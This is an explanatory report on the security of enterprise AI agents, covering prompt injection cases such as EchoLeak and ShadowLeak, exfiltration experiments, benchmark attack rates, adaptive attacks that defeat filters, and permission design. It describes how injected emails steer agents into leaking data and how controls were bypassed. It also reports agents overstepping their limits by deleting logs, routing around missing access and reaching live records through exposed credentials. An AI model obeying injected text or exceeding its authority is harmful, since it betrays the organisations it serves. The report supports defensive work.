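# Security risks of AI agents and reasoning models in enterprises

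## How AI agents and reasoning models differ from earlier AI tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through tools and using the result to choose the next one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Many companies now combine the two and give them access to email, files and business systems under company credentials. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 70% of 1,100 surveyed IT and security decision-makers said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Three in four reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, a category broad enough to include near misses as well as actual damage.

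The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an agent more loosely in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Both documents address harm done by an organisation's own agent, deployed for ordinary work, and not criminals' use of agents to attack other people.

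### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on text that produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes this process as nothing more than predicting the most likely next token from the text so far. That text, called the model's context, is a single sequence containing all the input the model has at that step, including instructions, documents, tool results and earlier messages.

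A model on its own can only output text. To act, it outputs a tool call, a structured request such as the name of a database query and the vendor number to look up. Separate software, called the harness, executes the request. The harness connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment (the laptop, server or container where the work runs). Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

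The Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement because every action passes through it. However, a harness does not necessarily keep an agent contained. OpenAI's guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises treating the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output other software must check before anything runs.

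An invoice agent in an accounts department, for example, can read the accounts mailbox, look up vendor records and request payments. When an email arrives with an invoice attached, the harness places it in the context with the agent's standing instructions (read). The model writes that it should compare the invoice with the vendor's record (reason) and emits a tool call for that record (act). The harness runs the query under the company's credentials and puts the result into the context (observe). The cycle repeats as the model compares the bank details, perhaps searches for the purchase order, and finally requests the payment or asks a person for help. Dehghantanha describes the loop as ending when the agent meets its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

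Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write this loop as a control system. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$, which is only part of the true state of the world around it. Three updates follow:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$$

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

Here $M$ is the agent's memory, $Z$ its written reasoning, $A$ the action and $E$ the feedback from executing an action. The function $\mu$ combines old memory with new material, and $\theta$ is the language model. The symbol $\sim$ means the system draws the value from a probability distribution, so the same invoice can lead to different actions at different times.

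Two features of the formulas matter for security. First, the observation $O_t$ is partial. The invoice agent sees the email and the vendor record, but not last week's conversation in which the finance director froze payments to that vendor. Second, anything in $O_t$ can influence the agent's reasoning, then its action, and then, through memory, every later step. One false sentence in an email can therefore still affect what the agent does ten tool calls after reading it.

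### What a reasoning model adds

The term $Z_t$ is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a reasoning model produces before it answers or acts. Before reasoning models existed, developers could get similar text from agents by prompting an ordinary language model to write a plan before acting. Reasoning models are trained to produce such text, and Arunkumar and colleagues note that developers can now limit how much of it a model generates.

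A reasoning model that only answers questions is not an agent, and an agent can run on a model that was not trained to reason. Acting and reasoning create different security problems. An agent can use tools to affect things outside the model, while a reasoning model produces a large amount of text that no employee wrote and that the customer may not see in full, depending on the product.

In the third formula, the action depends on the trace, which Arunkumar and colleagues take to mean that the written plan is the basis for what the agent does. This describes a design and does not establish that a given trace contains the considerations that produced the action. An auditor who reads "bank details match the record" in a trace still has to check whether they match.

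### The unexpected renewal

OpenAI's August 2026 guide compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice workflow. The three differ little when the invoice is routine and approved. The employee reviews and submits the invoice, the software matches it against fixed rules, and the agent interprets the request and uses its approved tools.

Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. In OpenAI's account, an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a manager. Conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task and attempt the payment.

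The payment system may allow the renewal because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. But a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts. OpenAI argues that a series of components can each permit a payment without the organisation having authorised the resulting commitment. It proposes task-scoped authority, which limits the agent's permission to the actions, resources and time one task needs. It also proposes an approval boundary independent of the agent, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments wait for a decision.

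The scenario is hypothetical, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often an agent would try to renew the subscription. It also assumes a careful employee, while many real subscriptions renew because a busy person clicked a button. The comparison with conventional software is more instructive. A payment program can do only what its developers wrote, so its rules both describe its job and limit what it can do. An agent's tools determine what it can do, while its instructions only describe what the company wants, and nothing enforces them unless somebody builds a separate limit.

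### What changes from a chatbot

A person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do, whereas an agent's tool call goes to the harness, which executes it. A hallucination, meaning a plausible statement with no basis, is a nuisance in a chat window. But if the invoice agent's model makes up a plausible account number to replace a missing one, the payment request will include that number. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, made the same contrast in its reply to NIST's request, saying that manipulation leads a chatbot to give a bad answer but an agent to take a bad action.

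The added risk depends on how long the agent works alone. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, thinks trouble is unlikely while a person is chatting back and forth with an agent, but that the risk rises dramatically when someone sets a long, difficult task and walks away. This is a practitioner's judgement with no measurement behind it, but it fits how agents work, since the more steps an agent takes without anyone reading them, the more chances an error has to cause real effects.

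An agent can affect security without changing any system. For example, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies may need approval before it sends anything. OpenAI points out that the agent will still have read sensitive records, and that the approval does not block every other way for data to leave. Assessments of an agent therefore often focus on its blast radius, the harm it can still cause with all enforced controls in place.

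Agents also differ in who writes their context. The user types most of it in a simple chat, but the invoice agent works largely from text that strangers wrote, since anyone who knows the accounts mailbox's address can write to it. As David C stresses, a language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text placed in an agent's context makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the agent retrieves. Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

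Finally, Dehghantanha notes that an agent system keeps conversation history, intermediate results and reasoning scratchpads between tool calls. To settle a disputed invoice, the model may copy a supplier's bank details, an employee's name and a line from a confidential contract into its trace. Each item came from a system with its own access rules, but the copies are kept wherever the harness or the model's provider stores the trace. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that gathering prompts, organisational data and access keys in one place makes agent systems attractive targets.

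### Three kinds of failure

It helps to sort failures by cause, because a control that stops one may do nothing about another.

In misdirection, someone outside or inside the company gets the agent to serve their own ends. A fraudster might email the invoice agent a bill with hidden text telling it to replace the vendor's bank details. In a scenario from the Australian guidance, an employee without the proper authority asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks who asked.

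An agent can do harm through error or overreach, without any hostile input. Anthropic gives three examples. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets when the user meant only that person's emails from the last month. An agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. In each case the agent stayed within its permissions but pursued the user's goal in a way the user never meant to allow.

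Anthropic argues that official frameworks do not cover such cases. NIST's guidance defines a security incident by a lack of lawful authority and by harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the calendar agent had authority to use the calendar, and the salary agent opened only documents it was allowed to read. NIST's request for information lists harm from uncompromised models among the novel risks, but it defines that harm by the same three properties, so Anthropic's objection is still partly valid. The salary case is the weakest evidence of novelty among the three, because a patient clerk with access to the same folders could have made the same deduction. The difference is that the agent needs less effort and may make the deduction while doing another task.

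Leakage can happen without an attacker or a mistaken action. For example, an invoice agent can pay the right vendor the right amount but also write the vendor's bank details into a trace that too many people can open. Misdirection and overreach can also cause leaks. In those cases, choosing the right remedy matters more than labeling the risk, because a filter for hostile emails does not stop an agent from writing out confidential text during normal work.

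Public incident records do not show how often attackers are behind the harmful actions of AI agents. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold Security has listed 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Only 24% included a full account of the root cause, so for most of them outsiders cannot say with confidence whether an attacker was involved.

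India's computer emergency response team confirmed in an October 2026 advisory that AI developers' models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached live business records, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. The models got in through credentials that the organisations had left exposed and through permissive cloud roles. None of the affected organisations had noticed; the developers found the access in internal reviews. These were research and evaluation agents rather than company deployments, so the cases show that overreach happens outside the laboratory, but not how often a company's own agent, such as one that handles invoices, would do it.

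### Old risks enlarged and risks new in kind

Excess permission was a problem before AI, but agents make it worse because they become more useful with more access. The Australian guidance gives the example of a procurement agent. To reduce friction, a company grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a privileged component that carries out a less privileged party's instructions. Both the pattern and the advice to grant only the privileges needed predate AI.

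Companies have long had to worry that outside software might contain malicious code, and this supply chain risk also applies to AI agents. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws across 11 frameworks, which are conventional bugs in new products. Agents also add a new risk, because the tools they call return text directly into the model's context. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both conclude that a compromised tool is both a code risk and a route for prompt injection. Anthropic adds that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after the customer has approved it, while a locally installed tool stays at a version the customer can inspect.

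The missing boundary between instructions and data is the strongest candidate for a new kind of risk. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness, which would leave companies to limit its consequences. Harmful overreach without any malfunction is also a reasonable candidate, since conventional software does not look for its own routes to a goal. Reasoning traces are only partly new as a risk, because companies already know how to protect stored text. But the system writes this sensitive record itself, and nobody decides in advance what goes into it.

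Specialists disagree about how much the novelty of agents matters for security. Dehghantanha argues that agents present a "qualitatively different attack surface". The Australian guidance recommends handling AI security within established cyber security frameworks because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that those who answered NIST widely agreed that agents bring novel threats, and agreed just as widely that basic security principles still apply once adapted. The first finding should carry less weight because NIST had asked specifically for threats unique to agents. That wording is less likely to explain the second finding.

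In a survey that Help Net Security covered, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but their practice lags behind this view. Only about a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option.

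## Prompt injection: how text an agent reads becomes an instruction

Most prompt injections that threaten the invoice agent are indirect, because outsiders write much of what it reads. In a direct injection, the attacker is the agent's user, such as a customer who types hostile text to a shop's refund agent.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a subclass of indirect injection, which it calls implicit, where software fetches the hostile text without anyone asking for it. For instance, many assistants automatically load a preview of any link in a message, which adds the page's title and description to the context even though the employee may never see them.

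Researchers often study injections alongside jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce something its developer forbids. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak goes against the intentions of the model's designer, while an injection goes against those of its user.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. A website might take a vendor's name from a search box and paste it into a query written in SQL, the language of most business databases. If a visitor typed SQL instead of a name, the database would run it, and the visitor could read or change everything stored there. David C puts the peak of these attacks around 2010. They are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer methods such as the parameterised query.

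A parameterised query reaches the database in two parts: the developer's query, with a blank in it, and the visitor's text, which fills the blank. The database works out which operations the query contains before it fills the blank, so it can only treat the text as a value to look up, whatever the visitor typed.

A language model has no equivalent of that first step. Suppose the company's instructions are the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and a stranger's email is the tokens $d_1, \dots, d_n$. For the next token $y$, the model computes

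$$P_\theta(y \mid s_1, \dots, s_m, d_1, \dots, d_n)$$

This formula does not separate the email from the rest of the context. Each of the email's tokens can shift the probabilities. This lets the model summarise the email, but it also lets a sentence in the email change the next tool call. Developers put markers around the different parts of the context, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence. Training teaches the model to give them weight, but nothing forces it to do so.

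David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. A database could store that CV safely without interpreting the text, but the model has to interpret it to score the candidate. David C also warns against relying on a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

This argument shows that a language model's design can't guarantee protection against prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Like David C, OpenAI doubts that the problem can be fixed completely, and it said so in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Some designs separate instructions from data in software outside the model, but this limits what the agent can do, and the model still confuses the two as easily as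 before.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Copilot searches for relevant items and puts them into the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from the description by Aim Labs, the researchers who found the vulnerability. An attacker who could email an employee could carry out the attack without an account at the company or the ability to ask Copilot questions.

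The attack started with an email that read like ordinary business correspondence. Microsoft's classifier for catching injection attempts let it through. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search brought the email into the context alongside internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing a link to an image on the web, with confidential details in the image's address.

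Two more controls should have stopped the leak at this point. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed the form of link in this answer. The other, a browser policy, allowed images to load only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. When the employee's application tried to display the image, that service passed the address, and the confidential details in it, to the attacker's server, and the employee saw at most a broken image.

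Copilot could not send email on its own, but the attack worked because the application displaying its answer loaded images automatically. A company that classes an assistant as low-risk because it is read-only can still lose data when the assistant's answers are displayed.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, published an advisory in June, and said it knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both describe a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network without privileges or any action by the user.

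Reddy and Gujral overstate somewhat when they call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker's prompt injection taking data from a production AI system, since the only known attackers were researchers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, from February 2024, in which a prompt injection in an email made the assistant search the inbox and put what it found into a link. Unlike with EchoLeak, the employee had to click the link for the data to leave. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

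A related attack, ShadowLeak, used a crafted email to extract inbox data through ChatGPT's Deep Research feature if the user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own laptops and browsers might have found no trace of it. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no known campaign against victims.

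### When the task succeeds and the data leaves anyway

EchoLeak shows that such a chain can work. Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often a simpler version works in the laboratory. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, placed fake secrets in its context and asked it each time to summarise a web page. The page contained instructions to send the secrets to a server the researchers controlled. They counted a leak when a request reached that server, regardless of the agent's answer.

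The experiment varied where the instructions appeared on the page (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions asked for one simple request or a more complicated series of requests. It ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and data leaked in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). The simple instructions worked in at least 97% of runs wherever they appeared, and the complicated ones in 60% to 90%. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

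In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received the summary they asked for, with no sign of the leak. A test that grades agents only on their final answers would have passed nearly all of these runs.

Lan and colleagues also tested defences against the simplest attack, again with 30 runs each. A standing rule never to follow instructions from web content cut the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Tagging the page as untrusted made no difference on its own, and combining the two measures gave a rate of 57%. The three-run difference between 67% and 57% is too small to mean much. The result for tags matters for EchoLeak because Reddy and Gujral suggest that separating outside content with such tags could have blocked that attack.

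A list of approved domains stopped every leak, although the agent attempted one in every run. But the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was obviously not on the list, whereas in EchoLeak the data left through an approved service. Their results for filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests are harder to interpret. The keyword filter triggered in only 23% of runs, yet no data leaked in any run, so something other than the filter must explain why the remaining runs had no leaks.

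The 88% figure comes from a small model with minimal instructions and secrets in plain view, so it can't be taken as an estimate for a current commercial agent. Lan and colleagues suspect that stronger models could do worse because they follow instructions more reliably, but the team did not test any, and developers' later figures mostly suggest the opposite.

### How researchers measure success, and the newest rates

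Attack success rate depends heavily on what the tester counts. Take a test with $N$ scenarios and $k$ attempts at each, and let $X_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ succeeds in scenario $i$ and 0 if it fails. The rate per attempt and the rate within $k$ attempts are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} X_{ij} \qquad \text{ASR}_{k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} X_{ij}$$

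The second formula counts a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds, so its figure is always at least as high as the first formula's. Readers can learn little from a reported figure without knowing which formula was used.

Test results also depend on where the attacks come from. AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools, comes with a ready-made set of attacks. A fixed set makes results easy to compare, but a developer can tailor a defence to it. Later tests have used attacks from contestants. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the United States and Britain, describe a large public competition in indirect prompt injection.

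Some of the newest reported attack success rates are very low. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 figures from a benchmark of indirect injections by Gray Swan, a security firm. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, though an outside firm built the test.

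Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting injected instructions is evidently a separate property from refusing a user's harmful requests.

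OpenAI publishes the inverse figure, a robustness score in which higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October 2026 scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these are shares of attacks resisted, the failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%. The 2.87% cannot be ranked against Opus 5's 0.2% because it comes from a different test and a second-hand account.

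Even for a single model, the success rate of prompt injection varies with where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The gap between tests was wider for Opus 4.8. Its rate per attempt was 0.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark, but VentureBeat gives 31.5% for its browser agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in the finished product. With those safeguards, the rate fell to 0.5%.

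An agent with a reported attack success rate of zero may still be vulnerable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. The larger problem is that attackers do not choose their attacks at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried one targeted attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

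### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The attacker reaches a 50% chance after 69 attempts. At the 0.2% attack success rate for Opus 5, that takes 347 attempts, which is a real improvement but not much of an obstacle to someone who can send email for almost nothing.

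However, the published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The table lists them with the rates for later models and the formula's predictions.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
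| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Every reported rate is below the prediction, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 companies, one of which has an agent that always falls for a certain attack while the other 99 are immune. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the attack 100 times to each company still breaks only one of them. More generally, if $p$ varies between scenarios and has the average $\bar{p}$, then

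$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^n$$

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is between 1% and 63%, depending on how independent the attempts are. This assumes the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. Sending one email to 100 mailboxes at the same company is closer to one attempt than to 100, because the same model reads the same text under the same instructions.

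An attacker who can see how an attempt failed can revise the next one, which may raise the chance of success well above the formula's estimate. Defenders can learn too. David C expects most attackers to need some practice, and suggests that failed tool calls could reveal them while they are still practising. If a company notices the third strange email and blocks the sender, the attacker gets only three attempts.

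### Whether reasoning models resist better

Reasoning could make a model either more or less resistant to prompt injection. A model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to notice that a request in an email has nothing to do with the invoice it is processing. But hostile text in the context can steer that reasoning as well as the action.

The clearest comparison of reasoning settings comes from Cisco, which tested 15 commercial models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks spread over several turns succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. Because the model was the same, the difference is good evidence that reasoning helped in that test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse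 under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that no public benchmark or model card Cisco reviewed showed this kind of difference between settings.

However, this result comes from one model, and Cisco's attackers talked to it directly. They could rephrase a request after a refusal, which someone who plants text in a document usually cannot do. VentureBeat's figures for the Opus 4.8 browser agent cover indirect injection. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time when the model reasoned and never when it did not, but that difference is too small to show that reasoning makes the agent more vulnerable.

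Differences among reasoning models are much larger. With reasoning on and safeguards off, VentureBeat lists browser rates from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 down to 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. A buyer who knows only that a product uses a reasoning model therefore knows very little about its resistance to prompt injection. The buyer would do better to ask for the rate in the configuration the company will run.

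### What training and filters achieve

Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them, or they can use a filter, usually a smaller model, to classify text as safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model. Both approaches had produced excellent results before Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

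Those papers had mainly used fixed attacks, or general-purpose ones with little computing power behind them. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are developed against a particular defence. Each attack was proposed, scored and, if it worked, kept and revised, and the cycle was then repeated. Depending on the experiment, a search program, a language model in training or a person did the revising. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

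The largest reversals came on AgentDojo. The benchmark's own attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against one specially trained model, and adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. Against two defences that reword or rearrange the prompt, attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four filters, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way.

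Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers effectively unlimited computing power and let the program attacking the filters see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider emailing the invoice agent normally could not see. But in a competition with limited feedback, more than 500 people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search program broke 69%. Few companies will face 500 motivated attackers at once. The study refutes the claim that these defences are secure, but it does not show that they are useless, and Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited layer against unsophisticated attacks.

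They also pointed to a more promising kind of training. In image recognition, models had become meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks during training against the current version of the model. OpenAI has since applied a version of this to language models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an internal model that OpenAI trains to find injections. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defending models earn one for resisting while still finishing their original task. Without the second condition, a model could score well by refusing to do anything.

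GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of unfamiliar scenarios in a replica of an arena that Dziemian and colleagues had built. Human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and is no more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

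That 0.05% measures GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to an attacker OpenAI had trained it against. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the model failed in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts, which implies an average failure rate of at least 1.5% per attempt. Part of the gap may come from the difference between direct and indirect injection. A company whose agent reads external email should still give more weight to the Gray Swan figure, because it covers indirect attacks and does not depend on OpenAI's own attacker.

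Adding more attacks to the training set does not necessarily close such a gap. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research from November 2026 in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. Thousands of collected attacks may be one attack repeated with small changes, and a developer who counts them separately will overestimate how much the model has learned to resist.

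## Tools and connectors: what an agent can reach

An injected instruction can do no more harm than the agent's tools and credentials allow. The same hostile email might make one agent write a misleading summary and another pay a fraudster, depending on which systems the company has connected to each.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose the invoice agent decides to pay a vendor. The model writes a tool call that names the payment tool and gives the vendor number, amount and invoice number. The harness passes the call to a connector, a program that gives the agent access to one outside service (called a server in MCP). The harness or the connector attaches a credential that identifies the agent to the payment system. The model doesn't need to see this credential, and OpenAI advises keeping credentials out of the context. The payment system checks the credential, makes the payment and returns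 a result, which the harness adds to the context.

A company can place a check at each point on this path. The table draws on OpenAI's list of control points and on *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol.

| Point on the path | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the call | Training and instructions to refuse or ask for help | An injection the model does not recognise |
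| Harness receives the call | Compare it with the task; ask a person to approve it | What the connector's code really does |
| Connector handles the call | Validate the parameters; limit the number of calls | Whether the request serves the task |
| Payment system receives the request | Check the credential, vendor and amount | Who caused the agent to ask |
| Network carries the traffic | Block unapproved destinations | Data sent to an approved destination |
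| Result returns to the context | Check its format; filter it for injections | Hostile text in ordinary wording |

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The payment system should therefore enforce the payment limit, regardless of the agent's instructions.

A check also works only if the request shows what the agent is trying to do. A call to a payment tool includes a vendor and an amount, but an agent that operates a website may send only clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that rules about clicks are brittle, and that checking only the final tool calls can leave gaps.

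### The confused deputy

The payment system cannot distinguish a payment the finance director wants from one a fraudster wants, because the agent requests both with the same credential. The agent can therefore become a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and Tymshare kept its billing file in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing information.

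The customer had no right to change that file, and the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler could not specify which authority the operating system should apply when opening a file.

Tymshare first let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. Customers who could not write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler, so the compiler could not have overwritten it for them.

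The invoice agent has the company's authority to pay vendors, while the sender of an email may only ask for payment. If the agent copies a new account number from the email into a payment request, the company's credential authorises a transfer to an account the sender chose. The agent is harder to fix than the compiler because its model cannot reliably identify whose text led to a call. But a developer could make the payment tool accept only an invoice number and have ordinary software take the account from the vendor record. An email could then no longer redirect the money, provided the agent has no tool for editing vendor records.

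Hardy's distinction also applies to the newest version of MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it no longer has sessions. A connector that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished batch of payments, now gives the model an identifier to send back later. The specification describes this identifier as a name and not a capability, so the connector should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. Without that check, an injected instruction could make the agent access another department's batch by sending its identifier.

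### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI compares agents by three related measures. The blast radius is the harm that remains possible despite the controls. The reachable surface is everything an agent can read, do or contact. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result an agent can bring about before a person or another system has to make a separate decision.

Suppose the invoice agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up vendor records, search purchase orders and contracts, open web links, reply to vendors and request payments. The payment system pays only approved vendors. It refers any payment above $5,000 to a manager, and every payment once the day's total reaches $20,000.

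The agent can reach all the data in those systems, every website, every email address and the bank account of every approved vendor. This is much more than the job requires, since processing one invoice takes a single vendor's record and perhaps one contract.

The financial part of the blast radius depends on how long a problem goes unnoticed. Let $n$ be the number of improper payments the agent makes each day, $L$ the limit per payment, $D$ the daily limit and $T$ the number of days before someone stops it. If managers approve none of the payments referred to them, the total loss $H$ satisfies

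$$H \le T \cdot \min(nL, D)$$

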